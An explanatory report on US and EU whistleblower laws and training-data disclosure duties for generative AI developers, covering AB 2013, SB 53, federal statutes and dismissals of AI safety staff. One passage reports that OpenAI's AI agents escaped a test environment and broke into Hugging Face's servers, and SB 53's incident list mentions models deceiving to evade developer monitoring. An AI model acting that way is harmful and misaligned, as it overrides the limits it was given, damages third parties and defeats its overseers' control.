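# Whistleblower protections and training-data disclosure duties for generative AI developers

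## What do whistleblower laws and training-data disclosure laws do?

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work to a superior, an authority or the public. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for such reports. Training-data disclosure laws require developers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound, video or code, to publish a description of their training data, the material the models learned from. California and the European Union now apply both kinds of law to AI developers.

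Both kinds of law address the same problem. A company that builds a model knows how it was built, what data was used and what the safety tests showed, but regulators, users and rights holders mostly do not. Rights holders are the people and companies that own the copyright in works the model may have learned from.

### How wide the information gap is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and safeguard most advanced models. They know least about systems that a company runs only for its own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. To establish that a law covers a developer, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and who uses it, but it has no power to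 demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what each makes public, and the average was just under 41. Training data was among the lowest-scoring topics. Companies earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and languages. Eight of the 13 earned no points for properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

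The average was 58 a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had since replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. The scores cover models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, before either California's or the EU's disclosure duties applied, so they show roughly what companies publish when no law requires it.

Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits to explain why developers disclose so little, since the lawsuits give a developer good reason not to list what it copied. They also found that disclosure depends heavily on company choice. IBM scored full marks on every question about data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral scored zero. But IBM is unusual. It sells to businesses, and it put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts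 the cost of a leading system built from scratch in the hundreds of millions. A company with more money at stake and more lawsuits may have more to lose from the same openness.

Other industries have had similar gaps. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, note that ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. They conclude that what companies publish needs independent checking, because a company can misdescribe what it knows. University scientists could study the atmosphere themselves, and they reached results similar to Exxon's. AI is harder to check in this respect, because outsiders cannot inspect a training run that took place inside a company.

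### How developers train a model, and on what

A generative model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. Before training, the developer collects data and filters it. Filtering removes duplicates and harmful content, and can also remove personal information, copyrighted works or text on dangerous subjects. The data a model learned from may therefore differ considerably from the data its developer collected.

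In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. A text model is usually trained to predict the next fragment of a passage, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same errors less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

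In fine-tuning, the developer adapts the base model with a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The developer may train the model further on one kind of material, such as radiological images, or reward it for giving answers that human raters prefer. This stage takes less computing power than training the base model, but a lot of human work.

Almost all models learn from publicly available data, as Wan and colleagues note. Developers use datasets compiled by others or gather the data with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. This data can still be under copyright. A photographer who posts a picture online, for example, still owns it. Developers are also running low on unused public data and have turned to other sources. They license archives from news publishers and online platforms, under contracts whose terms mostly stay private. They also use what customers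 type into their products, though those customers may not have known, and they pay people to write examples.

Developers also use synthetic data, which algorithms or other models generate. In distillation, for example, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's training data then indirectly shapes the new model, whose developer may not know what that data was.

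None of this is visible in the finished product. The weights contain no list of sources, and questioning the model is a poor substitute for one. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorize a passage and still not reproduce it, even when a user tries to extract it. If the model does reproduce the passage, the text may have come from several sources. Questioning also cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labeled it. Those facts are in contracts, internal records and the memories of staff.

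### What keeps employees silent

Staff could tell outsiders a good deal of this. Several ordinary features of their employment discourage them.

In nearly all of the United States, employment is at will by default, which means either side can end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract rules that reason out. Under this rule, an engineer who complains about a skipped safety test can be fired the next day without explanation. Whistleblower statutes create an exception by prohibiting retaliation, which is punishment by an employer for a report, such as dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or loss of equity. The employee must still connect the punishment to the report, which is hard when the employer didn't have to give a reason.

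A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal what one learns at work. Companies have sound reasons to ask for one. Competitors would want to see the design of an unreleased model, and the law protects a trade secret (information that has value because it is secret) only if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. But an agreement that covers all non-public information covers an alarming test result as well as the details of how the model is built, and an employee cannot easily tell whether a court would enforce it against a safety warning.

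Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism of the company even when the criticism is accurate and reveals no secret. Companies often ask people who are leaving to sign them, in return for money or as a condition of keeping it.

AI companies pay many employees partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in installments, commonly over four years. A person who resigns or loses the job halfway through usually forfeits the unvested part. Vested equity can also become a means of pressure, because shares in a private company have no open market and the holder may depend on the company for any chance to sell. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by declining to sign a lifelong non-disparagement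 agreement, before the company backed down. Most cases would never become public. Such terms can deter employees from speaking out even if the company threatens nobody, since an employee two years short of full vesting can calculate how much equity they would lose with the job.

### Duties to publish, duties to report and rights to speak

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, imposes a duty to publish by requiring developers to post a summary of their training data online. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer publication to confidential disclosure because journalists, academics and citizens' groups tend to notice harms before governments do. But competitors can also read what a company publishes, which gives the company a reason to write as vaguely as the statute allows.

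A duty to report to an authority sends information only to a government office. This suits details that would help a rival or an attacker. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers (companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public then depends on that office to understand the reports and act on them.

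A right to report without punishment protects employees who choose to speak, but does not require anyone to do so. It applies only if the report meets conditions on its subject, its recipient and the reporter's belief. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. Many statutes require a reasonable belief, so an employee who had good grounds stays protected even if the report proves mistaken. The recipient matters as much, because an employee who takes the facts to a newspaper may have no protection under a statute that covers reports to supervisors and the attorney general.

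*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower protections in more than fifty US federal statutes, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees who reveal corporate fraud. Under some whistleblower laws, employees can also sue or receive a reward for their information. The article argues that whistleblowers are especially useful where one side holds the information, as in AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* is more cautious, noting that an insider has to recognize a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept a career risk that the law reduces but does not remove.

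One statute can combine all of these. According to the official analysis of California's *SB 53*, large developers must publish safety documents and report incidents, and employees who speak up get new protection. This combination can help whistleblowers because many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous decision at an AI company may break no law. Once a statute requires the company to publish information, a false or missing publication may itself be a violation that an employee can report.

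### Laws, bills and drafts

An enacted law has passed the legislature and, in the United States, has normally been signed by a governor or the president. It takes effect on the date set in its text, which may be much later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which cover the safety of the most powerful models, are already law but do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

An introduced bill is a proposal that a legislator has formally filed. It binds nobody, and most bills never pass. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is an introduced bill in the US Congress, and the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, was still campaigning for its passage in October 2026. A bill can also fail after the legislature approves it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in 2024. A discussion draft is a text that a legislator or committee circulates for comment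 before filing a bill. It indicates what its sponsors want, but the wording can change completely.

In the European Union, a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, while a directive such as the one on whistleblowers sets a result that each state must reach through its own legislation. The AI Act also provides for a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with it.

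Courts can also strike down enacted laws, and in the United States a federal law can displace a state one, which is called preemption. AB 2013 is under challenge now. A lower court refused to stop California from enforcing it against xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and xAI made the same request to a federal appeals court on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision on that request as of November 28, so the disclosure duty still applies to xAI.

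The main instruments are these:

- **AB 2013 (California):** signed September 28, 2024; in force since January 1, 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data.
- **SB 53 (California):** signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026. Frontier developers have duties to publish and to report incidents, and may not retaliate against employees who make protected disclosures.
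- **EU AI Act, duties for providers (developers) of general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to do many kinds of task:** applicable since August 2, 2025; enforceable by the European AI Office since August 2, 2026. Providers must publish a training-data summary, among other duties.

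## How far does ordinary whistleblower law protect AI employees who speak out?

Most of the American laws that might protect an AI employee who reports a danger are older than the AI industry. Legislators wrote them to address accounting fraud, lawbreaking employers and wasteful government contractors. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, found that AI staff had no dedicated protection and relied on patchy state laws. SB 53 has since protected some AI staff, but only at frontier developers. The general laws protect employees reasonably well when they report a breach of law to an official or a superior. They give much less protection to employees who warn of a danger that no law forbids, and almost none to those who warn the public.

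### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He risked losing his vested equity by refusing to sign the non-disparagement agreement, which was part of a release that OpenAI gave departing employees. The release also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause threatening to do so should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it.

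Later that year he told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

Retaliation law, which forbids punishing people for making reports, was little use to Kokotajlo. OpenAI wanted everyone who left to promise silence, whether or not they had anything to report, and retaliation statutes do not usually cover contracts that prevent reports.

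On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to use vested equity to punish such criticism;
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organization;
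- to let staff raise such concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has tracked the careers of the named signatories. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Signing did not end these careers. But the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, and their experience would better show whether an employee can safely speak out.

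In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC rewards for tips. They also alleged that its ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that its policy had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, and it published the policy a few months later. Transformer found that the policy gave few specific guarantees. It also saw a conflict of interest, because reports go to the legal team, which would have to defend the company against them.

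The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement's wording alone can break the rule. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its exit agreements made staff waive SEC whistleblower rewards. The largest penalties have been much higher, and a J.P. Morgan subsidiary paid $18 million in 2024.

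This rule comes closer than any other general federal law to addressing the problem Kokotajlo faced, but it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A company could comply by adding one sentence that exempts such reports and keeping the rest of its agreement. Employees can't sue under the rule because only the SEC enforces it.

### Dismissals and resignations since 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks of confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which cited reporting by The Information. Aschenbrenner later said the company had told him that it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

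In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the weeks before, she had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The product was a version of ChatGPT that would produce erotica. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

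Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. According to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI fired him for repeatedly warning company leaders about the Grok chatbot's harmful outputs and security weaknesses. He had been due to present some of these concerns internally. At the time of the report, xAI had not responded to the allegations in detail, and no court had ruled on them.

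By September 2026, advocates were citing whistleblowers in their case for federal AI legislation. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside that summer's AI security incidents, without naming the whistleblowers. Kim's lawsuit may be one of these accounts, but Jacob Coxon's is more likely, as he had announced his resignation from Anthropic nine days earlier. Public Citizen, which signed the letter, had already responded to his resignation in *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*.

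Coxon, who had worked on model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Nolan also describes a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development.

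Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower, and he gave up equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before it would have begun to vest. But he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was warning about where the race between companies was heading. That may be more important than a single violation, but it is hard to fit into a statute that protects reports of specific wrongdoing. The July letter is also hard to fit, because it mainly advocated a policy.

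On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The firings followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incident.

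Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports this, along with Balesni's claim that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni also says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) by Koch, who campaigns for AI whistleblowers and sides with the researchers. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI technical error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

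OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It has published no evidence that would let an outsider choose between the two accounts.

### Which reports the general statutes protect

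Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, and who report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The protection applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety staff because their work consists largely of finding problems.

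LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps in section 1102.5. The statute does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law, although SB 53 now protects some staff at frontier developers who do so. It also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior. An allegation of copyright infringement, such as the one Suchir Balaji made about OpenAI's training data in 2024, fits the statute more easily than most safety warnings because infringement violates federal law.

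The October dismissals show another limit of the law, which protects reports only to certain recipients. Breaking into a company's servers may well be illegal, so section 1102.5 could cover information about the Hugging Face incident. But METR is a private nonprofit, and the section does not list outside evaluators among those recipients. If OpenAI did fire Korbak over what he told METR, he would probably need to show that he had also reported a suspected violation to a superior or an agency, and that this report contributed to his firing.

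New York's protection is broader. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected people who report what they reasonably believe to be either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger. Courts generally apply the statute only to people who work in New York, so it is of little use to most staff in San Francisco.

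Most other states protect only reports of illegal conduct. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, gives fraud, deceptive practices and theft as examples of what can qualify. An employee with a safety concern may therefore have to find a misleading statement to customers and report that instead of the danger.

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees who report suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, other fraud against shareholders, or a breach of any SEC rule. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate.

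The act covers companies with publicly traded securities and their subsidiaries. It has long covered Google and Meta, and recent listings have extended it to more of the industry. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, as Advisor Perspectives' *The Trillion-Dollar Trio Goes Public* (2026) notes, listed its shares in June. Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had confidentially filed draft listing papers by August, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, but a confidential draft does not bring a company under the act.

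Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect some employees of private AI developers. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act covers employees of a public company's private contractors. The case involved two employees of private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds, who had reported suspected misstatements in information for the funds' investors. The funds were public but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. An engineer at a private AI developer that supplies a listed company might rely on this ruling, but the Court did not decide how far the protection extends. Several lower courts have since required the report to concern fraud connected with the public company, so a supply contract alone is unlikely to be enough.

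The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers more money but sets stricter conditions. A person whose tip leads to SEC penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. The act's retaliation provision can also apply at private companies, which sell securities and can defraud investors too. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), however, the Supreme Court held that the provision protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and his employer fired him before he told the agency. An AI employee who reports a problem internally first, as companies usually ask, can therefore lose the Dodd-Frank retaliation claim if the company fires them before they go to the SEC.

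The federal statutes protecting government contractors' employees come closest to covering safety warnings. One applies to contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, the other to those of most civilian agencies. Both protect reports of gross waste, legal violations connected with a contract, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They do not limit protection to employees who work on the contract, or expressly require the danger to arise from it. In mid-2025 the Defense Department gave several AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. An engineer at one of these companies could reasonably argue that the law protects warnings about dangers unrelated to the contract. But courts have had little occasion to test that argument, and the civilian statute has an exception for intelligence agencies.

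The list of recipients is also limited. It includes members of Congress, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies), law enforcement officials, officials who oversee the contract, and people at the company who are responsible for investigating misconduct. It does not include an official at an unrelated health agency.

Protection from retaliation does not always settle whether an employee may hand over confidential material. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from trade-secret claims to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also applies to court filings under seal, and it covers contractors as well as employees. But it does not protect anyone's job or cover reports about lawful dangers. So an engineer in New York could have a good retaliation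 claim under section 740 and still face a dispute over the technical documents attached to the report.

None of these statutes gives general protection for going to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper about the company's accounting controls, because Sarbanes-Oxley lists who may receive reports and the media are not on the list. The Right to Warn signatories wanted companies to tolerate publication as a last resort, but private-sector AI employees in the United States have no general statutory right to go public.

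### How a retaliation claim works

An employee bringing a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, normally within 180 days of the punishment. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the filing, the employee can take the case to federal court. The employee must show that each of four things is more likely than not to be true.

First, the employee must show that they made a protected disclosure. They must have believed that the conduct fell within the statute, and that belief must have been reasonable for someone with the same training and knowledge. An engineer who feared that a model was dangerous but never connected the danger with fraud or an SEC rule has no claim under this act, even if they were right about the danger.

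The employee must then show that the employer knew or suspected that the employee had made the report. This is harder to prove if the report was anonymous, although anonymity may also prevent the punishment. The employee must also show that they were punished. Dismissal and demotion clearly count, as do threats and harassment that affect the terms of employment.

Finally, the report must have been a contributing factor in the punishment. This test is much easier to meet than one requiring the report to be the main reason. The employee may rely on timing, a sudden change in performance reviews, or lighter treatment of colleagues who broke the same rule. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, told his supervisor that trading-desk managers were pressing him to skew his reports, and the bank fired him soon afterward. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the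 verdict because the trial judge had not required proof of retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that employees do not have to prove such intent, so a manager can break the law without acting out of ill will.

The test can still work against employees. In 2025 the appeals court sent Murray's case back for a new trial because the judge had let the jury find for him if his report merely "tended to affect" the decision to fire him, when the report must actually have contributed to it.

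Once the employee has shown all this, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard for a civil case, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A valid reason for dismissal is not enough if the company would not otherwise have acted on it. In a dispute like the one over the October dismissals, the company would therefore need to show more than a breach of its information policy. Its case would be stronger if it had fired other people for similar breaches and weaker if it had ignored them.

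California applies the same two stages to section 1102.5 claims, as its Supreme Court confirmed in 2022. A related section of the Labor Code also creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of protected conduct. New York's section 740 is less favorable to employees at this stage because it has no contributing-factor rule and gives the employer a defense if it acted on grounds other than the report. Dodd-Frank's text has no contributing-factor rule either.

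Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one could prove the January dismissal was retaliation. That is fair if proof means establishing the company's motive, but California's test would not require the executive to do that. She would have to show that her objections qualified as reports of suspected legal violations and that they contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired her over the discrimination allegation anyway. The harder question for her may well be whether an objection to a product launch qualifies as such a report.

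What a successful employee receives depends on the statute:

- **Sarbanes-Oxley:** reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.
- **Dodd-Frank:** reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal fees. The employee can go straight to federal court and usually has six years to do so.
- **The federal contractor statutes:** reinstatement, back pay, other compensatory damages and legal fees. The employee first complains to the agency's inspector general.
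- **California section 1102.5:** damages and legal fees, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.
- **New York section 740:** reinstatement or pay in its place, back pay, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for willful or malicious retaliation.

The $10,000 penalty is trivial for a large AI developer, as LawAI points out, so any deterrent has to come from damages. Those could be substantial if they include equity that would have vested, but the value of shares in a private company is easy to dispute. Employees also cannot always take their claims to court. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employer cannot force a claim into private arbitration through an agreement signed before the dispute. The contractor statutes do not mention arbitration, and in *Robertson v. Intratek* (2020) a federal appeals court held that claims under the civilian contractor statute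 can go to arbitration. Claims under section 1102.5 often do too if the employee signed such an agreement, and the public may then never learn what the employee reported.

### A dangerous model and no broken law

Suppose an engineer at a privately held AI developer in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model gives a novice useful help toward making a dangerous pathogen. The company knows this. It has misled nobody and broken no law, and the engineer does not believe that it has. The engineer tells a manager, then writes to a federal health agency. The company fires the engineer for the letter.

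| Law | Does it help? | Why | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | The engineer reported a danger, not a suspected violation | A reasonable belief that the company had broken a law, for example by lying to a regulator |
| New York Labor Law 740 | No, because the engineer works in California | It covers public dangers, but generally only for people who work in New York | A job in the company's New York office |
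| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | The company is private, and the report alleges no fraud or SEC violation | A stock-market listing and a misleading statement to investors about the model |
| Dodd-Frank | No | The report did not go to the SEC and had nothing to do with securities law | A report to the SEC that the company had misled investors |
| Federal contractor statutes | Possibly | They cover public dangers, but only at contractors and grantees, and the health agency may be the wrong recipient | A federal contract and a letter to an inspector general or member of Congress |
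| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No | The engineer suspects no violation of law | A suspected violation, reported in confidence |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | The engineer was not trying to report a securities violation | An agreement that obstructs a report to the SEC |

Even in New York, or at a federal contractor, the engineer would have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. Federal courts that apply this phrase to government whistleblowers consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A test in which novices completed particular steps with the model's help is much stronger evidence than a general belief that AI makes biological weapons easier to build. The model being unreleased strengthens the company's defense, especially if the company plans to fix the problem before release. That defense is weaker if hundreds of employees already use the model or if thieves could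 steal its weights.

The result could be different if the company were listed on a stock exchange, even if the model were no more dangerous. If the company had told investors that its models gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, the engineer could report the test result as evidence of a misleading statement, and Sarbanes-Oxley might apply. The engineer would have no such claim if the company had disclosed the danger candidly. If the engineer posted the test results online, these statutes would probably not prevent the dismissal, and the company could also sue for breach of confidentiality.

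## What protection do California, New York and Illinois add for AI employees?

California's SB 53 could help the San Francisco engineer who has no claim under the general statutes. It covers reports of some dangers that involve no violation of law, and a federal health agency is probably a permitted recipient. But the engineer would have to work for a frontier developer in a job that involves managing serious AI risks, and would need good reason to believe that the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident.

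Illinois has copied most of these provisions in a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's AI safety law takes effect the same day but has no employee provisions. Workers in New York and Illinois can still report more kinds of danger than workers in California, because those two states have stronger general whistleblower laws.

### Who can report what under SB 53

California's employee provisions are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of its Labor Code. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Most of the provisions apply to every frontier developer, but only large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

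In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. That count is probably out of date. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue would count toward the threshold for large developers, and other companies' newer models may well have passed the computing threshold for frontier developers.

The strongest rights belong to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

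- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

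LawAI finds it unclear how many people this definition covers. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a broad reading could cover much of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report. The company also has some influence over who is covered, because it assigns responsibilities.

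Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can also report violations of SB 53. For example, a frontier developer violates the act if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large developer also violates it by departing from its published safety framework.

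Employees outside the covered group can also report these violations under the general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, a right that SB 53 expressly preserves. LawAI regards this as SB 53's main success. Before 2026, an AI company that ignored its own safety policy had often broken only a voluntary promise.

Only covered employees can make certain reports, and the definition of catastrophic risk limits what those reports can cover. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading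 the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada.

### A danger to 40 people, or to 60

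Suppose three people at a large frontier developer in San Francisco learn that a model gives expert-level help in making a chemical weapon, and each tells the state attorney general. One is a safety researcher who tests models for such dangers, one works in marketing, and one is a contractor who runs tests alongside the researcher. The first two columns of the table assume that the company has broken no law, and differ only in how many people they reasonably believe one attack could kill. In the last column, they report that the company skipped a test its published framework requires.

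| Who reports | Danger to 40 people | Danger to 60 people | Skipped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | No protection | Protection under SB 53 | Protection under SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| Marketing employee | No protection | No protection | Protection under section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | No protection | No protection | No protection, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |

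The threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so SB 53 would protect the researcher if the attack could kill 40 people and seriously injure 11 more. The researcher doesn't have to be right about the number, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe it. Even so, LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting, since nobody can calculate the harm from a new AI risk with much precision. LawAI also found no precedent for such a threshold in other states' laws on reporting dangers.

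The casualty threshold may matter less for weapons than the table suggests. A chemical weapon that could kill 40 people in one building could often kill 60 in a busier one, and the researcher's lawyer would argue this. The threshold matters more when the harm has a natural limit, as when a model acting on its own could shut down the systems of one small hospital.

All the deaths must also come from a single incident. If the model helped 20 people each poison three others, 60 people would die, but no single incident would come near the threshold. LawAI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives in this way without creating a catastrophic risk under the act.

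A report can also go unprotected because of how the harm is caused. LawAI concludes that the risk of a criminal directing a model to attack a hospital network falls outside the definition, however many patients might die, because the act covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The definition also excludes algorithmic bias in hiring, which Bloomberg Government gives as an example of AI's risks to society.

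The marketing employee is protected when reporting a skipped test but not when reporting a danger to 60 people. Most employees of a frontier developer are therefore safer reporting a breach of duty than a danger. Sometimes there is no breach to report. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, note that a developer must assess a model's catastrophic risks but does not have to update the assessment if someone later discovers a new risk. The public then depends on a covered employee being willing to report that risk.

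### Channels and remedies

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to tell the company first, and can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so a competitor cannot obtain them through a records request.

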